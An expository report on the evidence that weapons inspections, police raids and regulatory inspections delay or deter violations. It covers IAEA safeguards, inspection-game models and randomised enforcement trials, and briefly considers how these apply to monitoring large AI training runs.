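# Inspection and monitoring of prohibited weapons work: evidence on delay and deterrence, and its bearing on AI training runs

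## What delay and deterrence mean, and how inspection regimes work

Treaties forbid most states to acquire nuclear weapons and nearly all states to hold chemical or biological ones. Governments enforce these bans with inspections, police raids, economic sanctions and export controls. The effect of this enforcement is disputed. It may slow existing weapons programmes, persuade others never to start one, or do neither. The same question applies to artificial intelligence because some proposals for governing it would have inspectors monitor the largest computations used to train AI models.

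The case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, shows that police pressure can delay weapons work without deterring it. The cult tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s, and in 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) drew on prison interviews with former members in *オウム真理教*, the Japanese edition of a study first published in 2011. They judged the police plainly lax, yet found that even sporadic or merely expected investigations badly disrupted the weapons work, though such pressure might not be an effective deterrent. In the autumn of 1990, for example, police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. By one member's account, which Bleek recounts in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult expected a raid to follow and dismantled its weapons facilities. It returned to biological weapons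 in 1992, so police who were not looking for weapons had delayed the work by more than a year.

### Four effects and the traces they leave

Delay is the extra time a prohibited programme already under way takes to reach its goal. It leaves evidence, such as an abandoned building, a change of supplier, or engineers who remember a lost year. Its length is harder to measure, because nobody can observe when the programme would have succeeded if left undisturbed. Aum probably never had a lethal strain of bacteria, so it is doubtful that the time lost in its biological programme postponed a working weapon at all.

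Deterrence is a decision not to start or resume prohibited work because of the expected consequences. It leaves almost no physical evidence, since a government that considers a bomb and decides against it has no plant to inspect, and an outsider can hardly tell it from a government that never wanted one. The evidence has to come from archives and memoirs, or from statistics on which states start programmes under which rules. A selection effect in those statistics makes enforcement look weaker than it is, because actors who fear punishment never start and only the determined are left to be punished.

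Rollback is the ending of a programme that had already started. South Africa gave up six usable bombs, and Libya gave up a programme that had not yet produced any. Only the passage of time shows whether a programme has been rolled back or merely delayed. In 1991 the cult's dismantling of its facilities would have looked like rollback, but a year later it was clear that the work had only paused.

Displacement occurs when prohibited work moves to another place, method or supplier in response to enforcement. Aum, for instance, gathered its botulism bacteria from soil, presumably because investigators could have traced an order placed with a culture collection. Displacement is easy to mistake for success because inspectors find no violations at the sites they visit. It can also delay the work if the second-best method is slower.

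### The steps of a monitoring regime

*Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a study of four nuclear cases, uses "verification" to mean the whole process of determining whether a state is keeping its commitments. Inspections are one way to collect the information. The most developed system belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. It uses accounting, cameras, seals and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that no one diverts nuclear material to weapons. The basic rules are in its model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972). Their stated objective is timely detection of diversion, and deterrence "by the risk of early detection".

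The inspection process starts with a declaration, in which the state reports what nuclear material it has and where, except material still in mines or ore processing, and supplies design information on its plants. An undeclared site is a facility that a party had a duty to report but did not.

Accounting turns the declaration into arithmetic. For each zone of a plant, the state reports its opening stock, what came in, what went out, and what a physical count found at the end:

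material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing physical stock

The measured amount of missing material is rarely zero because every measurement has an error, so the IAEA states the amount together with its limits of accuracy. The gap matters if it could hide enough material for a bomb. The IAEA judges this against the "significant quantity", which Bunn, in *International Safeguards*, gives as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the fissile isotope, in highly enriched uranium.

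The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) gives an example of how material accounting constrains cheating. An enrichment plant of a given design takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium and produces 4 kilograms enriched to 90 per cent and 996 kilograms of depleted uranium. All 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235 in the feed must end up in the outputs, with 3.6 kilograms in the product and 3.5 in the depleted uranium. At that rate, about seven tonnes of feed yield one significant quantity. An operator who hid that product would have to falsify the feed or waste records to match.

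Cameras and seals help monitor a site between inspectors' visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container or used a piece of equipment, and online monitors track enrichment as it happens. Inspectors on site also wipe surfaces for dust, and a single microscopic particle can reveal enrichment levels, according to an account republished by Georgia Tech. The aim is "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what happened at a site. If the record is broken, later access may not restore it. In February 2026 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge in Iran and called for action "with the utmost urgency", according to PBS.

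Routine inspection is limited in scope. Under the 1972 model, inspectors see the records and agreed "strategic points", but have no general right to move around the site. They give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and at least a week's notice at most other facilities, though they may make some visits unannounced. Routine inspection of a reactor is capped at one-sixth of a person-year annually, or about two months of one inspector's time. The state can also object to individual inspectors. These limits were needed to secure states' consent, and the same text obliges the IAEA to protect industrial secrets and avoid hampering a state's economic development. The IAEA still carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*.

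None of these steps will reliably find a site that the state didn't declare. To find such sites, the IAEA relies on its own limited information and on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have satellites and spies (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Hidden stocks of weapons are especially hard to find. The National Research Council pointed out that a house-sized building could hold hundreds of weapons, and that instruments can detect their radiation only from about 100 metres or less, even when the weapons are unshielded. It thought informants were the most reliable way to find hidden weapons.

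Auditors can also compare old production records with physical evidence. Isotopes in the graphite of a retired reactor reportedly show its lifetime plutonium output to within about 2 per cent. This could expose a large false declaration, but in a large programme the margin of error could still hide enough plutonium for a small arsenal. The United States made 76.4 tons of plutonium in its graphite reactors at Hanford, and 2 per cent of that is about 1.5 tons, or nearly 190 significant quantities.

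A regime's detection probability is the chance that it detects a given violation within a given period. For example, a one-in-ten chance each year becomes about four in ten over five years if the years are independent (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41).

A political body decides whether a suspicion becomes a finding. At the IAEA, the Director General reports to a 35-member Board of Governors, which judges compliance. Under the model agreement, the Board can report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has occurred, even without proof that a bomb exists.

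The response is mostly up to governments, which can impose sanctions, cut off trade or attack the plant. Whether they have time to act depends on the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb once it decided to. Inspections every six months are little use if the breakout time is six weeks.

Other instruments supply only parts of this sequence. Sanctions are a response, and the prospect of them is much of the reason violators fear being caught. Export controls work earlier, by withholding equipment, and they also help the search because a suspicious order can point to an undeclared site. Police raids combine search and response. Cults and terrorist cells file no declarations, so there are no accounts to check or routine visits to make, and the police generally need grounds for suspicion before they can search.

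### What the main treaties allow

The 1972 text is the template for the comprehensive safeguards agreements that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires of its members without nuclear weapons. In principle, such an agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, and the IAEA can seek a special inspection beyond the agreed points. But a special inspection requires either the state's consent or a Board decision that the matter is essential and urgent, and this requirement is politically hard to meet.

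Inspectors had a poor record of finding secret programmes. According to *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, the IAEA had never definitively located a covert nuclear programme before 1991. Iraq's programme came to light through a war, South Africa's through its own admission and Libya's through secret negotiations with Britain and the United States. South Africa's case is weaker evidence against the inspection system than the other two, because the country had built its bombs outside the NPT.

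Iraq's near-success led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the IAEA's access so that it can look for undeclared nuclear sites. The model text dates from 1997. States that accept it report much more, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there. The IAEA told its Board that such visits in 2019 and 2020 found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran. By mid-2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, 144 of which also had an Additional Protocol. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists 47 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol at the end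 of 2024.

Baker finds no known major failure where a comprehensive agreement and a protocol were both in force, but repeated failures to detect undeclared sites under the older agreements alone. That difference is real, but the record cannot include programmes that nobody has discovered. States also choose whether to accept the protocol, and a government with a secret plant has good reason to decline. Access can also end after a state has granted it. In February 2026 Iran, citing acts of aggression against it, declared normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026).

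On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors the strongest right of entry. Members declare their weapons stocks and factories and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch. Inspectors also make routine visits to chemical companies that handle certain listed substances. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, declared or not, but none did so in the Convention's first 25 years. The inspected state may protect unrelated secrets but may not refuse the inspection, which only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's executive council can stop.

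The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no formal verification system, and it created no inspectorate or right of entry. Members have agreed to exchange annual reports, but many do not send them. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members hold vetoes. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Verification is difficult partly because bacteria multiply, so a member can cheat without keeping a large stockpile for inspectors to count, and because the fermenters that grow them have ordinary uses in medicine and industry.

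Some bans can be verified with little or no access on the ground. Baker describes a network of 300 sensor stations that pick up the acoustic waves and airborne particles from nuclear tests. Washington and Moscow tracked each other's missiles by satellite under some of their arms treaties and added on-site inspections under others.

### AI training runs as an object of monitoring

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and the largest use many thousands of chips for months. Its size is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws up to 700 watts. A run on 100,000 such chips for 90 days, at 40 per cent of peak speed, would come to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the chips alone could draw up to 70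 megawatts, not counting cooling. Large runs are a candidate for monitoring because, like uranium enrichment, they need large amounts of specialised equipment that inspectors could count, housed in buildings with a conspicuous power supply. A rule such as a reporting duty or a ban could apply only above a set amount of computing, called a compute threshold, which would leave smaller users alone. Baker argues that verifying rules on large runs could be about as manageable as nuclear verification has been, if engineers first develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' data and software, and if governments start with a limited system that they can later extend. The argument covers only industrial-scale training on specialised chips.

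## Models of when inspection deters

Whether inspections deter a weapons programme depends on what the violator stands to gain, what it stands to lose and how likely inspectors are to find it. In the simplest model, a government or group considers a prohibited project that is worth b to it if nobody notices. If inspectors catch it, it gets no benefit and loses P, through sanctions, lost trade or an attack on the plant. Inspectors come with probability q and, once there, notice the violation with probability d, so they catch it with probability qd. The expected value of violating is

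(1 − qd) × b − qd × P

Obeying the rules is worth zero, so violation does not pay when

qd ≥ b / (b + P)

In an example where the gain b is 1, a state with a lot of trade and many allies might lose 4 if caught, so a detection probability of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 is enough to deter it. A state already under heavy sanctions might lose only another 0.25, so deterring it takes a detection probability of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

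More frequent inspection cannot always make up for poor detection. If inspectors miss half the violations at the sites they visit, even certain inspection would not deter the state with 0.25 to lose. At an undeclared site, where d might be 0.1, certain inspection deters only actors that would lose at least nine times what they would gain.

The same arithmetic produces the selection effect. With a detection probability of 0.5, every actor that would lose more if caught than it would gain if undetected complies, so inspectors catch violators only among the other actors.

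Wrongful accusations weaken deterrence because a state that obeys may be punished anyway. If an honest state had a one-in-ten chance of suffering the full penalty of 4 by mistake, obeying would be worth −0.4, and the detection probability needed to deter it would rise from 0.2 to 0.28. The IAEA generally keeps the false-alarm probability in its accounting tests low (for example, 1 per cent) to limit how many discrepancies it has to investigate.

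Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, note that in many applications analysts can estimate payoffs such as b and P only very roughly or not at all. They also recall a dispute at the IAEA, where administrators wanted a single detection probability to express the inspection effort needed to deter states from violations, although states have different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they wanted "a technical solution of a political problem". In the examples above, a detection probability of 0.5 is more than enough to deter one state but too low to deter the other, which supports Bennett's point.

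### Inspectors who adjust their effort

The deterrence condition treats the inspection rate as a given, but inspectors have budgets and can respond to what violators do. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, argued that ignoring this leads to false conclusions about penalties. He called the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaves as if alone on his island.

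His main example is a game between drivers and police, who choose at the same time. Drivers want to speed only if the police are absent, and the police want to patrol only if drivers speed, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. In equilibrium, each side randomizes at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options.

The same logic carries over to weapons inspections. Suppose that an inspection costs the inspector c and that catching a violation is worth v. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the violation rate times d times v exceeds c, which gives the equilibrium

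violation rate = c / (d × v)

inspection rate = b / (d × (b + P))

The penalty P affects only the inspection rate. With c = 1, v = 10 and perfect detection, the actor violates 10 per cent of the time whether the penalty is 4 or 9. Under the heavier penalty, the inspector inspects 10 per cent of the time instead of 20, which cancels the extra deterrence. Tsebelis found that rewards for obedience fail in the same way. On his account, a government that wants fewer violations has to change the inspector's incentives, for example by making inspections cheaper.

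Even in this model, the size of the penalty affects the violation rate at one threshold. Suppose inspectors miss half of all violations and the other numbers stay the same. If the penalty is below 1, the actor always violates, because even constant inspection doesn't deter it. Once the penalty passes 1, the violation rate drops to 20 per cent, and further increases don't lower it.

Tsebelis extended his result to economic sanctions, where the target moves first and another government decides whether to punish it. This extension is doubtful because the result holds only if the inspector must act without knowing whether there is a violation. If the other government can see the violation before it decides, and prefers to punish, then a target that foresees this will obey whenever the penalty exceeds the gain. His empirical support was also indirect. It came from a 1978 review for the US National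 Academy of Sciences, which had found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime.

Other theorists accepted parts of Tsebelis's argument and criticized others. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, thought that his general critique of analyses without a strategic opponent still held despite the objections. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, answered his critics with two more models, one in which each side had incomplete information about the other and one in which the players had more strategies. In both, heavier penalties again changed what the police did but not the amount of crime.

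Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, objected that the two sides' payoffs are linked. In their example a tax office collects the fines, so a larger fine makes catching an evader more valuable to it. If the tax due is 100, an audit costs 10 and the fine equals the tax, their formula gives an evasion rate of 5 per cent. With a fine three times the tax, evasion falls to 2.5 per cent, even though the office audits a quarter of taxpayers instead of half. They also doubted that real players randomise, because each option gives the same payoff at the equilibrium, which leaves neither side a reason to keep to its exact rate.

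The objection holds for taxes, but weapons inspectors don't collect fines. Broad sanctions or a military strike also harm the governments that carry them out, so a heavier penalty may even make a confirmed violation less welcome to them. In the formula, this lowers v and raises the violation rate.

### Committing to a rate in advance

Tsebelis's result depends on the inspector being free to inspect less. If a treaty binds the inspector to a rate just above the deterrence threshold, actors no longer gain by violating and the violation rate falls to zero. A heavier penalty then deters more actors at the same inspection rate. Tsebelis held that his equilibrium would survive even if the police chose their rate first, because they would lower it again once the public obeyed, but a binding commitment would prevent them from lowering it.

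Theorists had studied commitment long before this exchange. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the study of inspection games to the arms control problems of the 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model of an inspector checking on a party that may want to break a legal obligation. The aim is to find the best inspection scheme, ideally one that induces the party to obey.

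Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed an early inspection game in 1962, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains and generalises. The inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover, and the violator can count the visits. In a game with two periods, one inspection and one intended violation, the violator gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if inspectors catch it. An inspection in the first period leaves the second unguarded. The inspector does best to visit in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise to save the visit for the second. The violator can then expect to gain 1/3, whether it violates in the first period or waits to see what the inspector does.

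In 1966 Michael Maschler changed the game in two ways. He treated a caught violation as a bad outcome for the inspector too, because the regime had failed to prevent it. He also let the inspector announce a random schedule and commit to it, for example by spinning a roulette wheel whose odds the other side could verify. The inspector then uses essentially the same odds as before, but the other side obeys for as long as any inspections remain. At those odds the other side is indifferent between obeying and violating, but the inspector could make obeying the better choice by raising the odds of inspection very slightly.

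The gain from commitment can be large. If the inspector in the two-period example regards a caught violation as half as bad as an uncaught one, von Stengel's formulas give a violation probability of 7/9 without commitment and 1/3 with it.

That remaining third consists entirely of cases where the inspector has used up the only visit in the first period. Commitment therefore delays the violation until the inspections run out, and deters it altogether only if they last to the end. In a longer example, an inspector has three visits to spread over twelve months, and the violator loses 4 if caught. The inspector covers a quarter of the months, which is above the simple threshold of 0.2, but by the same formulas a violator that can count the visits and wait still expects to gain about 0.22. An inspectorate with a fixed allowance would do better to hide how many visits are left, or to keep some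 in reserve.

### How many items to check, and how soon

In practice d depends on how much inspectors check during a visit. The IAEA plans its checks around the significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. In the IAEA's current safeguards glossary, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for uranium enriched below 20 per cent, which needs further enrichment for use in a bomb.

Inspectors rarely measure every item in a store. The glossary gives a formula for the number they should pick at random:

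n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here N is the number of items, β is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of items the operator would have to falsify to obtain the material. Suppose a store holds 500 items with 2 kilograms of plutonium each. To remove 8 kilograms, the operator must empty at least four items, so D = 4. For a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, inspectors must check 500 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or 219 items. The IAEA also commonly uses levels of 50 and 20 per cent, which would take 80 and 28 checks.

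If inspectors are certain to come and their instruments never fail, 28 checks are enough to deter the state that would lose 4. Deterring the state that would lose only 0.25 requires a detection probability of 0.8, which takes 166 checks.

The formula assumes negligible measurement error, but real measurements have errors that an operator can exploit. The operator could take half a kilogram from each of 16 items instead of emptying four. Inspectors would then need only 68 checks for a 90 per cent chance of picking an altered item, but they would have to notice that a quarter of its plutonium was missing. The glossary therefore separates the chance of selecting a falsified item from the chance of identifying it as false. Detection requires both, so inspectors may have to divide their sample between quick checks for empty containers and more precise measurements for small losses.

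Detection also has to come before the violator has a weapon. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Oxides and other unirradiated compounds of these, including mixtures and scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
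| Uranium enriched below 20 per cent, or thorium | 3–12 months |

These conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out transport and final assembly. The IAEA's inspection goal for a plant has a quantity component, which is to establish that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over an accounting period. It also has a timeliness component, which sets periodic checks during the year to rule out an abrupt diversion of that size. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an older edition of the glossary, under which detection time should roughly match conversion time. Detection time could be longer in states where the IAEA had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity. To match conversion time, inspectors would need to check a plutonium oxide store every few weeks, but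 could leave months between checks on spent fuel.

Avenhaus and Krieger turn timeliness into a condition for deterrence. In their model an operator gains more the longer a diversion goes unnoticed, and pays a penalty when inspectors find it. It stays legal if

expected detection time < penalty / gain per unit of time

They work this out for a plant with a complete stocktake at the end of each year that always reveals any diversion. Without other visits, an operator that starts in January has four quarters before detection. They then add one surprise visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. If that visit never misses a diversion, the longest expected detection time the operator can secure falls to 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months. The operator then complies if the penalty is more than 11/6 times its gain per quarter. Inspectors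 can choose this schedule without knowing the operator's payoffs, because the probabilities that lead to the earliest expected detection of an operator determined to cheat are also among those that deter an operator who can be deterred.

Frequent visits and thorough ones are partly interchangeable. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a store of 100 sealed casks of spent fuel, where breaking one seal would give access to a significant quantity of plutonium. To hold the expected detection time to six months, inspectors could check 84 seals in one visit, 50 in each of two visits, or 46 in each of three. One visit needs the fewest checks in total, but at five minutes a seal, checking them would take seven hours, and inspectors on a one-day visit may have only two or three hours for seals.

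### How delay adds to deterrence

Export controls and the need for secrecy can make a weapons project slower. This also adds to deterrence, because a longer project gives inspectors more chances to find it. If they detect it at a constant yearly rate λ, independently from one moment to the next, the chance of finishing a project of T years unseen is

exp(−λT)

At λ = 0.3, a one-year project has a 74 per cent chance of finishing unseen and a five-year project only 22 per cent. Putting the detection probability, 1 − exp(−λT), into the deterrence condition gives the shortest project that does not pay:

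T ≥ ln(1 + b/P) / λ

For the state with 4 to lose, this threshold is about nine months, so it is already deterred from a one-year project. The state with 0.25 to lose is deterred only once the project takes about 5.4 years, so it would still go ahead with a five-year one. An actor that would lose exactly as much as it would gain has a threshold of 2.3 years, so stretching the project from one year to five deters it. In this model, delay deters actors in the middle of the range and makes little difference to those who were already deterred or who have almost nothing to lose.

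Delay does not always raise the chance of detection. A violator may work slowly to stay hidden, using a smaller building and fewer suppliers. If this doubles the length of the project and halves the yearly detection rate, λT is unchanged and so is the chance of finishing unseen. Moving the work to a place that inspectors watch less closely has a similar effect.

Detection in the last few months may also come too late. If governments need a year to agree on a response and carry it out, only detection in the first four years of a five-year project comes in time, and the project's chance of success rises from 22 to 30 per cent. A one-year project would always succeed, however good the inspectors were, which is why a breakout time shorter than the response time is so damaging.

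The assumption of independence is probably the weakest part of the model. Inspectors who overlook a site this year may overlook it next year for the same reason, for instance because no intelligence agency knows about it. Suppose inspectors can never find half of all secret sites and find the other half at a yearly rate of 0.6. The average rate is still 0.3, but the chance of finishing a five-year project undetected is 52 per cent. The simple formula therefore greatly overstates the risk of detection for a long project at a site inspectors can never find.

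### Models in which inspections have mixed effects

In the models discussed so far, better inspection only makes violation less attractive. It can have the opposite effect when a state wants its rivals to suspect that it has weapons. General Hamdani, an Iraqi Republican Guard commander, called Saddam Hussein's policy of encouraging this suspicion "deterrence by doubt". Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström argued in 2008 that such doubt can be a cheap substitute for a bomb. If inspectors reveal that the state is unarmed, it loses that protection and may build real weapons to get it back.

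In *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, Benson and Wen (2012) tested this argument by comparing two games. In both, a powerful government faces a weaker one that may or may not be strongly motivated to acquire nuclear weapons. The powerful government can attack, do nothing or offer to pay the weaker one to disarm. In the game with inspections, it can see whether the weaker government has armed but not how motivated that government is, while in the game with ambiguity it can see neither.

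In some cases, ambiguity preserved peace without weapons and was better for both sides. In most cases, however, inspections were more likely to lead to peace and to prevent proliferation. Ambiguity could even cause a war, and so lead a state to arm even though it had no use for the bomb in peacetime. The powerful government attacks if it would lose little by doing so compared with the expected threat and with the concessions needed to satisfy a motivated opponent. The weaker government foresees this and arms whatever its motives, because weapons would help it in the war.

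Benson and Wen also found that inspections can make the powerful government more willing to pay for disarmament, because it is less likely to waste its money. Their comparison favours inspections partly because inspectors in the model always see whether a state has armed. Real inspectors often miss undeclared sites, so a real regime lies somewhere between the two games. A state that fears attack may then have reason to obstruct inspectors even if it has nothing to hide.

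The monitor's own interests can also weaken deterrence. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson model a government, such as the United States, that discovers a violation and can either publicise or conceal it. A second state may arm if it learns of the violation. The monitor may conceal the violation if the second state would arm only in response and pressure would not make the violator give up its programme. It reports the violation if the second state would never arm, would arm anyway, or can work out the facts for itself, because concealment would then achieve nothing.

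This has an awkward consequence for deterrence. The violators whose offences stay secret are the most determined ones, and in the model they escape the sanctions that publicity would bring. The deterrence condition needs another factor, r, for the chance that a monitor acts on what it finds:

q × d × r ≥ b / (b + P)

If r is one half, inspectors must catch 40 per cent of violations, rather than 20, to deter the state with 4 to lose, and no detection probability can deter the state with 0.25 to lose. Yet keeping a violation secret may stop the second state from arming, so full disclosure could strengthen deterrence against the first violator and still leave more states with weapons.

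Carnegie and Carson contrast this kind of monitor with an international body such as the IAEA, which in their model cannot conceal what it finds. In practice the IAEA is only partly independent, because a government that prefers silence can withhold a tip about an undeclared site and so make the agency less likely to find it.

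## Randomised trials of raids and inspections in ordinary law enforcement

Nobody can assign weapons inspections at random. Governments send inspectors where they already suspect something, so inspected states differ from other states before anyone arrives, and comparing the two groups is a poor way to measure what the inspections did. Police forces, tax offices and safety agencies deal with thousands of similar cases and can pick at random which ones to raid, audit or visit. The only controlled measurements of the effects of raids and inspections come from this kind of work.

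### How quickly the effect of a raid fades

Police in Kansas City, Missouri, tested their raids on crack houses in a randomised trial between November 1991 and May 1992 (Sherman, Beatty and Rogan, 1993, *Raiding Crack Houses*). An undercover officer or an informant first bought drugs at a house, which gave the police grounds for a search warrant. If the block had produced at least five calls to the police in the previous 30 days, a researcher opened the next numbered envelope, which contained either "raid" or "no action". Of 207 cases, 104 were assigned to a raid and 103 to no action. Police carried out 98 of the raids, in which a squad of eight broke down the door, handcuffed everyone inside and searched the house. The drug squad then left both groups of blocks alone for 30 days.

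Calls to the police from the blocks assigned a raid fell by 18 per cent, from 1,059 in the month before to 865 in the month after. Calls from the control blocks fell by 10 per cent, probably because every block had entered the trial after a bad month. The raids therefore account for a drop of about 8 percentage points, or less than one call per raid, and would have looked about twice as effective without the control group. Reported crimes fell by 24 per cent on the raid blocks and 10 per cent on the control blocks, which is about one crime prevented for every three raids, but this difference could be due to chance.

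The gap in reported crime between raided and comparison blocks grew for two days after a raid, then shrank, and had gone by about day 12. That date is approximate because the researchers compared running totals, and the totals for the full 30 days still favour the raided blocks. The longer report on the trial, *Micro-Deterrent Effects of Police Raids on Crack Houses* (Sherman, Rogan and colleagues, 1995), gives one to two weeks as the time the effect took to fade.

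Only 23 raids led to an arrest, and those raids worked no better than the rest. The seller had often left by the time the police arrived, and the people they did arrest were soon free again. Dealers lost little that they could not replace, so the effect came from fear. The 12-day effect suggests that fear alone wears off fast, but it is a poor guide to how long a raid would set back a weapons maker, because a weapons workshop takes longer to rebuild.

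The raids also brought in information. The share of blocks where residents called a drug hotline rose from 67 to 94 per cent among raided blocks and fell from 69 to 59 per cent among the others. Sherman and colleagues thought residents had become more willing to report dealing, since a raid was unlikely to have increased it. For weapons inspections, this increase in reporting may matter more than the brief fall in crime, because informants are important in finding hidden sites. However, people who inform on their own government run far greater risks than callers to a hotline.

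Tax audits have a longer effect. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited half of them and deliberately left the other half unaudited. A year later, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Both the earlier audits and the letters had significant effects on self-reported income, so an audit still influenced reporting in the following tax year.

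One plausible reason for the difference is that taxpayers have to file again with a tax office that now has information about their affairs, while crack dealers could expect the police to move on. Kansas City residents reported 4,837 suspected dealing locations to the hotline in 18 months, but the drug squad carried out only 739 raids in 1992, its busiest year.

The Danish letters come closest to testing the threat alone, since nobody had to visit the recipients. But the recipients were already filing returns, so the letters could change only how honestly they filed.

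### More inspections or better-aimed ones

California's workplace safety agency inspects some employers at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly chosen workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US Congress that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to jobs, wages or sales.

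This is good evidence that inspections can change behaviour, but deterrence may explain only part of the effect. Employers gain nothing from an injury, and an inspector may point out a hazard that nobody had noticed, whereas the people who run a secret weapons plant already know that they are breaking the rules. The comparison firms also knew that an inspector might come, so the 9 per cent measures the added effect of a visit and leaves out any effect of the threat of inspection, which both groups faced.

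Factories that save money by polluting are closer to deliberate violators. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that doubling inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat barely raised compliance. They randomly chose 481 of 960 highly polluting plants for extra visits. According to J-PAL's summary, each of the 481 was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had about a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. The evaluation funder 3ie (2019) reports that visits rose from roughly two a year to four, and that inspectors cited the plants for more violations.

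The extra visits achieved little partly because they went to plants at random. Normally, the regulator sent inspectors where it expected the worst pollution. Half the plants got fewer than one visit a year, while the dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the trial's data and estimated that visits to plants the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the finding that doubling the visits did little.

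The other weakness, in terms of the deterrence condition, was that the trial raised the inspection rate for plants that mostly faced small penalties. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that regulation imposed most of its costs on extreme polluters, and that an average visit in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary visit.

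The conference paper *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* reached a similar conclusion about federal workplace inspections in the United States. It also used a simulation, and estimated that inspectors could prevent 66 per cent more injuries at the sites they visit, at no extra cost, by choosing those where a visit would help most.

These results are compatible with the inspection games, in which the inspector does best to act at random, if the inspector bases the number of visits to each site on suspicion and chooses the dates at random. But targeting inspections well takes information, and the Gujarat regulator had poor information about emissions even from plants whose addresses it knew.

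### Monitoring on a known schedule

Air pollution monitoring in the United States offers a natural experiment, in which an existing rule creates the comparison a researcher would otherwise have to set up. The Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure airborne particles only every sixth day and publishes the dates before the year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images of the air around 1,193 sites in 563 counties between 2001 and 2013 to examine what happened on the other five days.

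Air pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days. The gap was above 7 per cent when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual legal standard, and there was no gap when pollution was far below it. A monitor on this schedule would understate average pollution by about 1.3 per cent in general, and by more than 5 per cent in the months when a county was most at risk of penalties.

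Several checks suggest that the schedule caused the gap. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day or around monitors of pollutants with no legal limit. After the agency retired a site, the gap there closed, even though monitors elsewhere still ran on the same days.

The retired sites also help to show whether polluters had moved their emissions to other days. After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the former monitoring days and barely changed on the rest. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on monitoring days without making up for it on others. A weapons programme that stopped work every sixth day would take 20 per cent longer to finish, and inspectors who came only on those days would never see it running.

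The largest gaps between monitored and unmonitored days tended to appear in counties with many makers of wood products, whose plants run at about 60 per cent of capacity and can shift production to other days. Coal-fired power stations often run around the clock and would find it very costly to stop for a day. Local governments, which face penalties if a county breaks the standard, also seem to have helped reduce pollution on monitoring days. They were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on those days, and such warnings reduce traffic.

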